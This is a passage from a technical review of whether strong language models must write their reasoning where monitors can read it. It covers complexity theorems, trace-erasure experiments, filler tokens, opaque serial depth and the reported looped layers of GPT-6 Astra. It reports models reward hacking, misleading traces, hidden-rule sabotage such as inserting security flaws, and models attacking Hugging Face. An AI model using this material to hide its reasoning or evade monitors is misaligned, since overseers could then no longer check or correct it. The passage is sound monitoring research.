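The theorem ignores constant factors, so it does not apply to a checker that always writes a tenth as many tokens as the reasoner. It also does not show which everyday tasks need long traces, because the time hierarchy theorem constructs artificial hard problems. The case of traces shorter than the input is still open, as is whether a logarithmic factor in length makes a difference. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) considers a more natural task, repeated function composition, and shows that a single attention layer needs a trace that grows at least as fast as √N, where N measures the size of the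 problem.

The hierarchy theorem applies to models that are given only the problem. If the checker is also given the reasoner's trace, a small token budget does not prevent it from verifying that trace, provided local checks are enough to test each step.

A checker's limited computing power can matter more when it has no reasoning trace to check. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a filter much weaker than the model it protects cannot always separate harmful inputs from harmless ones.

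### Can many short traces replace one long one?

A developer could run a checker many times with short traces and take a majority vote, instead of letting it write at length. This is faster because the runs can happen in parallel, and each token takes less compute because attention has less text to cover. Voting also improved the scores of the proof checkers that Naik and colleagues tested, but it can't replace a long trace on a serial task.

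*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman et al., 2025) studies a graph made of two separate, identical parts. The model is given a start s and two possible destinations, t₁ and t₂, and must decide which one is connected to s. One trace of polynomial length is enough, since the model can explore the graph step by step. But if TC0 does not contain L, a majority vote over polynomially many traces of constant length does barely better than chance on some graphs. The traces and the vote together still form a constant-depth circuit, because the traces run in parallel and the vote adds only a majority gate.

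This theorem covers only traces of constant length. To study longer ones, Mirtaheri and colleagues use a simplified model in which each step of the trace looks up the neighbours of one node. Suppose the graph consists of two paths of m edges each, with randomly numbered nodes. A model can always find the correct destination with m − 1 lookups, but with (m − 2)/2 or fewer it is right exactly half the time, because the parts of the graph it has seen look the same whichever destination is correct.

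Matching one long run can take exponentially many shorter ones, even when each shorter run is long enough to contain the shortest route. In one family of graphs, the route passes through d junctions, and from each junction one path reaches the next in l steps while another takes 2l. A run that starts at the first node and moves only to nodes it has already seen has to guess at every junction. The shortest route takes l · d steps, but a run with noticeably fewer than 1.5 · l · d lookups has an advantage over guessing that shrinks exponentially with d. A majority vote over such runs then needs exponentially many of them to be right two thirds of the time. A single run with slightly more than 2 · l · d lookups almost always succeeds.

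Real transformers are not limited to this kind of search, so the exponential gap is not a theorem about them. However, experiments on such graphs showed a similar pattern in both a small transformer trained on the task and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Within a range of trace lengths, each model needed many more runs to make up for a slightly shorter trace.

A panel of brief checkers can become more reliable on tasks that its members can already do to some extent, but it won't solve problems that require a long series of dependent steps.

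### Replaying the larger model

The usual proof of a hierarchy theorem has one machine run another from its description and then give the opposite answer. Le and colleagues used padding instead because they saw no clean way for a transformer to take another transformer as input. A checker that could take the reasoner as input and run it could recompute everything the reasoner did, including work it didn't write down.

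In principle, a small model can reproduce the reasoner's forward pass by writing out the arithmetic. The pass consists of multiplications, additions and comparisons, and takes only polynomial time to compute. So there is a transformer with a fixed number of layers that can take the reasoner's weights and text as input and work out the reasoner's next token, even if the reasoner has far more layers.

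Replaying the reasoner in a single pass is much harder. In *Fixed Universal Transformers*, Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) construct a transformer with fixed internal weights that can imitate any attention-only transformer with the same number of layers and heads. The matrix that turns tokens into vectors encodes the weights of the model to imitate. Even a transformer with random internal weights can do this, with probability 1, if its vectors are long enough. But with L layers and H ≥ 2 heads, any construction that copies the attention patterns needs vectors with more than H^(L/2) entries. For 32 heads and 100 layers, that is more than 2²⁵⁰.

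*On the Existence of Universal Simulators of Attention* (2025) constructs a single transformer that can simulate any one-layer encoder of a given size. Neither result shows that a model with fewer layers can simulate a deeper one. Chen and colleagues' theorem rules this out in general for narrow decoders, because an L-layer model that could simulate every small model with L + 1 layers could also solve the lookup task.

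If a reasoner has a trillion parameters and uses all of them for each token, a forward pass takes roughly two trillion operations (one multiplication and one addition per parameter), not counting attention. Even if a checker could replay each operation in writing with only one token, it would have to write two trillion tokens to reproduce a single token of the reasoner's trace. At 100 tokens per second, this would take more than 600 years.

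The best known method, Li and colleagues' log of memory changes, needs far more tokens. With trillions of weights and steps, it takes roughly 1,700 tokens per instruction, ignoring constant factors. Each token of the reasoner's trace then takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ tokens and about a million years, and a trace of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 times as much. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If that fraction were one twentieth, each token of the trace would still take about 50,000 years.

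The input would also be too long. At one token per weight, the reasoner's weights alone would fill a 256,000-token context window about four million times.

A small model is therefore expressive enough to replay a large one, but doing so would take too much computation. The hardware that runs the large model does the same arithmetic routinely, so an overseer who has the weights would run the large model again instead.

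## Which of its steps must the strong model write down?

A checker can judge only what the reasoner writes, but Korbak and colleagues argue that a model can't keep all of its reasoning off the page when a task is hard enough. Their case for reading traces rests on four claims:

1. The most dangerous things an AI system might do, such as sabotage or copying its own weights to another computer, probably require planning ahead and avoiding detection.
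2. Such planning takes a long series of dependent steps, and the system needs a working memory for the intermediate results.
3. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough series of steps has to pass through the text.
4. Models learn from human writing, so by default people can understand this text.

Only the claim about layers is mathematical. The others are judgments about current models, and Korbak et al. call it an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

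### Needing to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues distinguish models that need to write their reasoning from models that tend to. Reading reasoning traces has already exposed misbehavior, because some models wrote phrases like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in how their training was scored. It is unclear how much of this success depended on the models needing to write their reasoning. If exploiting the flaw took only a few steps, a model could have done it without writing anything.

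If a model strictly needs to write a step down, it needs to under every setting of its weights, so training can't remove that need. But training can easily change a model's tendency to write steps down. For example, a developer who rewards short traces may teach a model to leave steps out. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had little control over the content of their traces, and that this control declined with longer reasoning and more post-training. Eight months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. Training can also make traces easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that makes them more informative about what the model then does, without telling the model which behaviors a monitor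 is looking for.

### What if someone replaces the trace?

He and colleagues turned the idea of need into a theorem. Let a model write its trace as usual, but before it answers, replace the trace with text that doesn't depend on it, such as dots, random words or the question again. They call this an erasing intervention. Their Necessity theorem states that

succₙ(π^Φ) ≤ shallowₙ(d, s),

where the left side is the accuracy of the model π after the replacement Φ, and the right side is the ceiling of the task. The constants d and s, which limit the circuit's depth and size, depend only on the model and the kind of replacement. The proof has three steps:

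1. The answer now depends only on the problem and the new text. The passes that wrote the original trace no longer influence it, so leaving them out doesn't change how often the model is right.
2. Two stages remain. A shallow procedure produces the new text, and one forward pass reads it and answers.
3. Each stage is a constant-depth circuit, so the two together are as well, and by definition no such circuit can beat the ceiling.

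If TC0 ≠ NC1, a model that is always right on A5 with its trace can only guess on long lists without it, regardless of its training. At constant precision, the same argument applies to PARITY without relying on a conjecture.

### Can a shallow process write the trace instead?

The Depth theorem covers attempts to produce a similar trace by a quicker route. Suppose a shallow procedure looks at the problem and writes imitation traces. Let ηₙ be the average total variation distance between its traces and the model's own, which is the largest difference in the probabilities that the two assign to any set of traces. It is 0 if the two write each trace equally often and 1 if they never write the same one. Then

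succₙ(π) − shallowₙ(d, s) ≤ ηₙ.

The proof replaces the model's own trace with the imitation. For a fixed problem, each possible trace leads to the right answer with some probability between 0 and 1. The average of this probability changes by at most the total variation distance between the two trace distributions, so the swap lowers accuracy by at most ηₙ. But the swap is also an erasing intervention, since the imitation is produced without access to the original trace, so the accuracy afterwards can't exceed the ceiling. If a model is right on 90% of long A5 lists, any shallow imitation of its traces must therefore have a total variation distance of at least 0.88 from them.

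The theorem doesn't require any particular step. To multiply 1,024 shuffles, a model can write the running products from left to right, which takes 1,024 rounds, each depending on the one before. It can also combine the shuffles in pairs, which takes about as many tokens but only ten rounds. The theorem allows both because it requires only that the number of rounds keep growing with the length of the problem. He et al. also prove that the bound doesn't count any part of the trace that a shallow procedure could fill in from the rest. The reasoner can leave such parts out, even though they might have helped a checker.

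He et al. conjecture that a transformer with logarithmic precision needs at least about n / log n tokens to solve the A5 task reliably. But their definitions allow models whose vectors grow polynomially with n, and the conjecture can't hold for those models. One pass of such a model can use lookup tables to combine (log n)² shuffles, so n / (log n)² tokens are enough.

### Erasing real traces

He and colleagues tested the prediction on four-layer transformers trained to write the running products of up to 128 shuffles from A5. With their own traces, the models scored 1.000 at every length. Replacing the finished traces with filler, random tokens or a fixed template reduced accuracy to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, about what guessing gives (0.0167). Other models, trained partly by reinforcement learning on final answers, scored 0.709 to 0.804 with their traces and 0.014 to 0.019 without them.

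The Qwen3 models received the task in words and could write a trace of up to 2,048 tokens. The researchers then either kept the trace or replaced it with filler of the same length. The table shows Qwen3-32B's accuracy on this task and on three others that a constant-depth circuit can solve perfectly.

| Task | Ceiling | Length 4, own trace | Length 4, filler | Length 8, own trace | Length 8, filler |
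|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | About 1/60 | 62% | 1% | 29% | 1% |
| Addition modulo 60 | 1 | 60% | 1% | 14% | 1% |
| A solvable but not commutative group | 1 | 65% | 3% | 24% | 1% |
| Counting marked items in a text | 1 | 99% | 97% | 97% | 38% |

The researchers had expected filler to do little damage on the last three tasks, but accuracy on the two group tasks collapsed just as it did on A5. The model worked through all the groups one element at a time and didn't use the shortcuts that two of them allow. PARITY is an even clearer example. Small transformers that had learned to write a trace fell to about 50% accuracy when the researchers erased it. Yet 15 of 18 models of the same design learned to solve PARITY almost perfectly without a trace after being trained to predict the running parity at every position.

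A large drop therefore shows that a model relied on its trace, but to show that it needed the trace, one also has to know the task's ceiling.

Nobody knows how much competition mathematics models can do without writing down their steps. When filler replaced their reasoning traces, four open models' scores fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Qwen3-32B's score fell by 69 points on the 2025 AIME, a harder contest for American high school students, and by 82 on the 2024 AIME. Without their traces, the models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500, and the largest model solved the most. Some of these answers may come from memory. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), found that Claude Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% of problems from such well-known collections without written reasoning, and that it did no worse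 on the harder ones.

Qwen3-32B solved 13% of the 2024 AIME problems with only the first quarter of its trace and 60% with the first three quarters. Both figures are slightly below the share of problems for which the truncated trace already stated the answer.

Shuffling the sentences of a trace barely lowered accuracy, but shuffling all its tokens lowered it to the level of an empty trace, even though the right answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled traces. He and colleagues attribute this drop to the serial work needed to put the tokens back in order. But in their guide to such experiments, they caution that a drop after shuffling may only mean that the final pass can't handle text in this form. Shuffling the tokens also hides which number was the conclusion.

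### What can a model do with a row of dots?

Filler tokens are irrelevant text between the question and the answer, such as a row of dots. A pause token is a special symbol that the model is trained to use for this purpose. Theorists call such blank tokens padding. Each extra token gives every layer another position to compute at, so the model can do more work in parallel. But the tokens are the same whatever the model computes, so no intermediate result gets back to the first layer.

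Letting a model write its own dots doesn't help much either, even though it could in principle store information in their number. If there are at most polynomially many dots, a circuit can try every possible number in parallel and pick the one at which the model would stop.

In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) prove that constant-depth transformers with polynomially many pause tokens solve exactly the problems in AC0 at constant precision and exactly those in TC0 at logarithmic precision, which is the most that constant depth allows. Their construction assigns a pause token to every gate and every wire of a circuit. One transformer layer copies the gates' values onto the wires, and the next adds up the inputs at each new gate, so two layers reproduce one level of the circuit. They also prove that, at constant precision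 and with weights that may differ for each input length, transformers without pause tokens solve strictly fewer problems.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) uses logic to show that padded transformers with vectors of fixed length can solve every problem in TC0. Each such problem corresponds to a formula about positions in the text, with quantifiers such as "there is a position i" and "for most pairs of positions i and j". For a text of n tokens, a formula with k variables needs nᵏ padding tokens, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. With 100 tokens and three variables, that is a million padding tokens. The model evaluates the innermost part of the formula at all these tokens at once and then works outwards, one layer at a time.

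Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) first showed, in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, that a transformer could learn to use dots. They gave a four-layer model a list of short digit sequences and asked whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. The model could not learn the longer versions of this task when it had to answer at once, but with dots it always answered correctly. In the solution they had in mind, each dot adds up one pair, the next layer looks for a third sequence that cancels the sum, and the last token checks whether any dot succeeded. The model learned to use the dots only from examples whose steps could all happen in parallel. The commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on standard benchmarks.

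Some newer models do benefit from added text that contains no new information. Greenblatt told Claude Opus 4.5 to answer 907 fairly easy competition problems immediately, and its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included the numbers 1 to 300 after each problem. Repeating the problem five times worked equally well. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic. Counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46% to 57% on nested calculations and from 72% to 82% on multiplying four-digit numbers, but several other models gained nothing. These gains are small compared with those from written reasoning.

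Filler may also help for reasons other than extra computation. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' tests on an open model, the benefit remained when the filler positions could not attend to the question. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found gains of up to 12 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, mostly in smaller models. But Greenblatt saw little or no benefit in the weakest models he tested.

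In some cases, though, the model works on the problem while it reads the dots. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations in which each value depends on the one before. Adding the dots raised its accuracy from 31% to 61%. When they copied the hidden vectors at the dots from one problem into another, the model's answer often changed, and in 6% of cases it gave the answer to the problem the vectors came from.

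Brauer and colleagues also looked at where the intermediate values appeared. Without filler, the values appeared layer by layer at the position of the answer. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the token that stated it. The dots thus seem to support a wider version of an ordinary pass, as the theory predicts, rather than a step-by-step derivation. An overseer with access to the hidden vectors could often follow this work, since the intermediate values were recovered in 82% to 94% of cases. A checker that reads only the text could not, because the text contains dots in place of the values.

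### Does the text have to make sense?

The theorems require the trace to carry information that the model uses, but they don't require anyone else to be able to read it. Suppose a model tracks shuffled cups by writing down their arrangement after each move in a private code, where the name of each of the 60 arrangements stands for a different arrangement. Its answers can still be perfect, and erasing the trace still reduces it to guessing. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains models to write similar traces, made of abstract tokens that don't correspond to human language.

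A trace in plain English can mislead too. Baherwani and colleagues rewarded an open model when it answered correctly but its trace misled its untrained version. The model learned to state the right answer early, write "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong one. It ignored that later argument and gave its first answer, but the untrained version accepted the argument.

A model's written reasoning can fail to support its answer even when nobody rewards this. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that models often reached correct answers through invalid traces when there was no monitor and no pressure on what they wrote. This happened more often on harder problems, where a reader would most like to rely on the text.

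Researchers call a trace faithful if it describes the reasoning that produced the answer. Whether a trace is faithful is independent of whether the model needed to write it. The model needs the private code for the cup task, but anyone who reads the arrangements literally will get a false account of its reasoning. When a model adds 2 and 3 and writes "2 + 3 = 5", the trace may be faithful even though the model didn't need to write anything.

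A checker that only has to confirm the answer does not need the trace to be faithful. If it requires the running products to be written in ordinary notation and tests each one, it will reject the private code, and any trace it accepts proves the answer regardless of how the model found it. No comparable test exists for the model's motives. A valid proof shows that the theorem is true, but not why the model chose to prove it or what else it considered.

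### What can stay off the page?

A model can leave unwritten anything it can compute in a single pass, and a harmful decision may be very simple. Take a coding assistant that inserts a security flaw whenever the prompt mentions a certain company. A single OR gate over all positions can detect the name, so the trace need not mention it. Writing the program may still require pages of reasoning, all of which could look innocent. Baherwani and colleagues showed on a small scale that Claude Opus 4.5 could sometimes apply a simple hidden rule from its instructions while solving a visible task, without writing anything about the rule. Filler made it succeed more often. They don't claim that this would get past a monitor in a realistic case.

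Korbak and colleagues accept this limit and expect fewer dangerous tasks to require written steps as models become able to do more within their activations. This is consistent with the theorems, which concern problems of growing length and don't specify the length at which a particular model must start writing steps down.

The length of reasoning that models can do without writing it down has already increased. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The institute took problems that models can solve without written working and estimated how long they would take a strong competition student. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports a figure of about 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and at most 6 minutes for the earlier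 models tested. OpenAI's November study links this ability to progress in pretraining, finding that base models that predict text better also reason better without writing out their reasoning.

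## How do looped layers and hidden-state reasoning change what a reader can see?

Current transformers have to carry out long reasoning through the text because of how they are designed. A developer can change the design so that a model takes more steps between written tokens. The trace may look the same, but each token can then result from a longer computation that nobody can read.

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it writes the next token. If a 60-layer model runs every layer twice, information passes through as many steps as in a 120-layer model, but the developer stores only 60 layers of weights. The model still writes a reasoning trace in words.

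Hidden-state reasoning, also called latent reasoning, replaces written reasoning steps with vectors. Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues at Meta proposed in 2024, takes the vector from the model's last layer and feeds it back into the first layer in place of a token. A model can repeat this many times and then write only its answer, so a checker that reads text has no reasoning trace to check.

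### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a crude way to compare such designs because there is no fixed rule for what counts as one layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead proposes measuring opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation that a system can do without passing through something people can interpret.

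They treat the whole process of answering a question as one large circuit. Each forward pass is a copy of the network, and the token it writes is an input to all the later copies. Some points in the circuit count as interpretable: the question, the answer and, in an ordinary language model, every token of the trace. For each interpretable point u, let fᵤ be the function that computes u from the interpretable points before it. Then

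opaque serial depth = maxᵤ min_C (length of the longest path in C),

where C ranges over the circuits that compute fᵤ and whose size is at most polynomial in the number of weights. Without the size limit, a giant lookup table could make a deep computation look shallow. The gates work on numbers instead of bits. One gate can add, multiply or compare two numbers, or apply a function such as a square root to a single number.

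In an ordinary transformer, later layers can pass results back to the first layer only through written tokens, so a chain of computation that the reader can't see is never longer than one forward pass, however long the trace is.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a network is usually intractable. Any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound, however, and the network's own operations already form one. The algorithm measures its depth:

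1. Start at an interpretable point and trace back through the operations that produce it.
2. Count 1 for an operation on one or two numbers. For a sum or maximum of n numbers, count log₂ n, rounded up, because two-input gates have to combine the numbers in pairs.
3. Add each operation's count to the largest total among its inputs, and stop at interpretable points.
4. Repeat this for every interpretable point and keep the largest total.

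Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The hidden units use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Operations on the longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply by a weight (1), ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply (1), add four products (2), ReLU (1) | 4 |
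| Output | Multiply (1), add four products (2) | 3 |
| Whole network | | 9 |

Widening the hidden layers adds little to the total depth. With 1,024 units in each layer instead of four, each of the two sums takes ten levels instead of two, so the depth rises from 9 to 25.

In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the 1-billion-parameter version has an opaque serial depth of at most 4,490 at its maximum context length, and the 27-billion-parameter version has at most 11,662. These bounds were calculated by hand. Doubling the context length adds only 8 levels to the smaller model's bound and 20 to the larger model's.

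They also released a program that does the calculation in seconds, though its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher. It gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, which has about as many active parameters. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. But the mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers and Gemma has 48, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts.

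### How depth grows in other designs

The measure separates designs most clearly on long texts. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the length of the vectors and T is the number of tokens. The growth rates omit constant factors.

| Design | Opaque serial depth | Longest opaque path |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a readable trace | L · (log T + log D) | Up through the layers once |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) · log D | Up through the layers and along the text, token by token |
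| Transformer with K hidden-state steps | K · L · (log T + log D) | Up through the layers K times |
| Any model with a lasting memory of hidden vectors | No bound in terms of L, T and D | Through every earlier use of the memory |

A recurrent network carries a hidden vector from each token to the next. If the vector has D = 8,192 numbers, each token adds about log₂ D = 13 levels to the opaque path, so a text of 100,000 tokens allows a path of about 1.3 million levels. The path has no such limit if the system has a lasting memory, because the system can read a stored vector, work on it and store the result for the next conversation.

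These figures are also upper bounds, and some recurrent models are much shallower than the table suggests. Mamba, for example, is recurrent, but a circuit can combine neighbouring updates to its hidden vector in pairs, as with shuffles. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts it as only moderately deeper than a transformer, even though it usually runs one token at a time.

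### What counts as readable?

All these numbers depend on which points count as interpretable. If hidden vectors counted, Coconut would be no deeper than an ordinary transformer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't define "interpretable" precisely, but they suggest two kinds of evidence that a point qualifies. One is that people can use the information there to answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is that training pushed that information towards imitating human writing, without pushing it strongly in another direction.

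Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turn the second idea into a rule that one can apply before training a model. Tokens count as an interpretable bottleneck if they meet three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- Practically every token it can write there got its meaning from that training or has a fixed meaning that people understand. New symbols and raw vectors don't qualify.
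- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, for example as a code for its activations.

The rule deliberately counts a trace as readable even if it becomes garbled during ordinary reinforcement learning. A model that drifted into a private code for its cup arrangements would therefore keep its low depth, although no reader could follow the code. The abstract tokens of *Thinking Without Words* don't count as readable, because the developer added them to the vocabulary, so the depth is a single pass's depth times the number of steps.

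The two groups disagree about token mixtures, a method that feeds the model a weighted blend of several likely tokens instead of one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still consider a trace of these blends interpretable, because it consists of ordinary tokens and training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues consider it opaque, because the model's original training didn't include blends. For a trace of 1,000 steps, whether it counts as interpretable changes the depth by a factor of about a thousand.

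Even readable text doesn't always contain the reasoning. Diffusion models for text revise a whole draft at every step, and the drafts can be in plain English. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one draft has the answer 8 and the next has 7, so a reader can tell that the model changed its answer but not why.

### The formula and the open models

Sheffield and colleagues also changed the gates. Theirs can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may have at most 10²⁶ of them. For a standard transformer, this gives

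depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the length of the vectors and S the length of the text. The logarithms come from the long sums inside each layer. Take a model with 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a context of 256,000 tokens. Each layer contributes 4 · 13 + 18 + 17 = 87 levels, so the depth is about 8,700. Doubling the context adds 100 levels, while running all the layers twice adds 8,700. If the model instead took 1,000 hidden-state steps, the depth would be 8.7 million.

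No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 by this measure, and according to the paper, it would be surprising if any closed model had more than twice that. Among open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. The paper estimates that depth would double only every three to four years if current trends continued. Running a model's layers twice would therefore add as much depth as several years of growth at that rate.

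### Why a depth bound doesn't measure skill

Sheffield and colleagues' bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model is 1,954, less than half the earlier 4,490. The new bound is lower because its gates can do several operations at once and its circuit computes in parallel some quantities that the hand calculation treated as successive steps. Two bounds are comparable only if the same method produced them, so Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies report a secret model's depth as a multiple of an open model's.

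A bound also doesn't depend on what the weights have learned, so an untrained network gets the same number as a trained one with the same design. Some depth is useless for reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, runs a repeated rescaling of a 16-number table twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run adds 100 levels of depth, for a total of 12,200. The rescaling uses no learned parameters, and Sheffield and colleagues consider the resulting high score a flaw in their definition.

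But a circuit of modest depth can do a lot of computation. One of these gates can combine two shuffles of five cups, so a circuit of depth 20 can combine a million shuffles. Yet the 24-layer models that Merrill and Sabharwal trained on this task, whose circuit depth is in the thousands at most, tracked only about 310 shuffles. A bound of 8,700 levels rules out only computations that need a longer chain of steps, and nobody has proved that any practical task needs one.

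### Latent steps buy depth, written tokens buy size

Hidden-state reasoning also changes how many steps a task takes. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares it with written reasoning on computations represented as circuits. A model that writes its reasoning can use one token per gate, so the number of tokens it needs grows with the circuit's size. A looped or hidden-state model can hold the values of many gates in its vectors at once and compute a whole level of the circuit in each iteration, so the number of iterations grows only with the circuit's depth.

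Multiplying 1,024 shuffles in pairs, for example, takes about 1,023 written tokens but only about ten latent iterations. The model has to be large enough, because the number of parameters in Xu and Sato's construction grows with the size of the circuit.

Let TCᵏ be the problems that polynomial-size circuits with majority gates can solve at a depth proportional to (log n)ᵏ. At logarithmic precision, with vectors that may grow polynomially with n, Xu and Sato prove for every k ≥ 1 that

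- about (log n)ᵏ latent iterations solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, and
- about (log n)ᵏ written tokens solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹.

The bound on written tokens holds because a constant-depth circuit can simulate log n successive tokens, so simulating (log n)ᵏ tokens takes a depth of only (log n)ᵏ⁻¹. With log n steps (k = 1), latent reasoning can compose permutations and find paths in graphs, while a model that writes log n tokens stays in TC0. Both statements are theorems, but concluding that latent reasoning is more powerful requires the conjecture that TCᵏ⁻¹ and TCᵏ differ.

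Small models trained on four tasks followed the same pattern. The table shows how accuracy depended on the number of loops or written steps.

| Task | Looped model | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 64 group elements | 0.8% with 4 loops, 100% with 6 | 0.8% with 16 steps, 100% with 32 |
| Evaluating an arithmetic expression | 99.4% with 4 loops | 82.5% with 64 steps |
| Finding out whether a route exists | 99.0% with 6 loops | 88.2% with 32 steps, 100% with 64 |
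| Counting the edits between two strings | 90.7% with 8 loops | 94.8% with 64 steps |

Repeatedly combining 64 elements in pairs would also take six loops. But fewer iterations don't necessarily mean less computation, because each loop recomputes the vectors for the entire text, while writing a token computes them for only one new position.

Xu and Sato also find an advantage for written reasoning. A model that samples its tokens can estimate a quantity by running many random trials in its trace. In their setup, latent reasoning is deterministic until the model writes an output token. They prove that if randomised algorithms are strictly better than deterministic ones at approximate counting, written reasoning can approximate some counts that latent reasoning cannot. That assumption is doubtful because it conflicts with the widely held conjecture that every efficient randomised algorithm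 has an efficient deterministic counterpart.

The ten latent iterations are harder to check than the 1,023 tokens. A checker can test every intermediate product in the tokens, but the iterations leave it only the final result, which it can't confirm in a single pass for long lists if TC0 ≠ NC1.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 this stopped being a question about research prototypes. On the first of the month, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used looped layers in GPT-6 Astra, its next model. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, recounts. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in hidden vectors.)

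Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes him as saying that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said that the company cared deeply about reading traces, but that the technique was fragile and getting less reliable for reasons that didn't depend on architecture.

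Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, reports that several OpenAI researchers said the company had limited Astra's looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Kahn also writes that a looped model's only output in natural language is its final answer, but that describes pure hidden-state reasoning, not looped layers. Reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress a visible trace, as the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out. A looped model does more work per token and so may need fewer tokens, but the same is true of a larger ordinary model.

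OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the model's traces are less useful to monitors than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's section on training does not mention looped layers.

| Claim about Astra | Who made it |
|---|---|
| It uses looped layers | The Information |
| OpenAI limited the looping to keep traces legible | OpenAI researchers, according to Kahn |
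| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki, in a public post |
| It is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, in the system card |

The number of loops was still not public when Sheffield and colleagues wrote about the case, and they say only that reporting suggests there was looping at all. GPT-4's depth is also secret. They think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors and still fit Pachocki's statement.

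Many of the critics worried less about Astra than about what might follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed to a July incident in which OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Reading the models' traces was one of the few ways to reconstruct what had happened.

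Greenblatt, a co-author of Sheffield and colleagues' paper, asked whether OpenAI had set the number of loops low for now and could easily raise it. An ordinary model can't be deepened this way, because adding layers means training a deeper model. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* offers some reassurance. According to its literature summary, which an AI model wrote, one research model with 3.5 billion parameters used 32 loops on average, but the largest published looped model, with 20 billion, uses only two. More loops may not be worthwhile in larger models, though nobody outside the leading companies knows.

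### How low does a bound have to be?

Looping alone is little reason for extra concern if two models have the same depth. It is harder to say how much depth is safe. Fabien Roger had earlier proposed counting a model as reasoning mainly in text if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through readable words. He estimated that GPT-3's forward pass takes about 400 serial operations, so a model that looped it 250 times between readable words would still qualify.

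Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, considers such limits far too loose. He asked experts on circuit complexity, and they agreed that a bound on depth achieves little unless it is very low. The shuffling experiments support him. By Merrill and Sabharwal's fit, going from 24 to 48 layers would raise the number of shuffles a model can track in one pass from about 310 to about 10,000. He and colleagues measured a smaller gain. If loops work as well as extra layers, doubling the depth can much more than double the work a model does without writing it down.

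### The objection about shared caches

A small number of loops limits opaque depth only if information can't flow from later loops back to earlier ones. When generating text, a transformer caches the keys and values from earlier positions to avoid recomputing them. Normally each layer reads only its own part of the cache. A looped model can likewise keep a separate cache for each loop, which prevents this backward flow.

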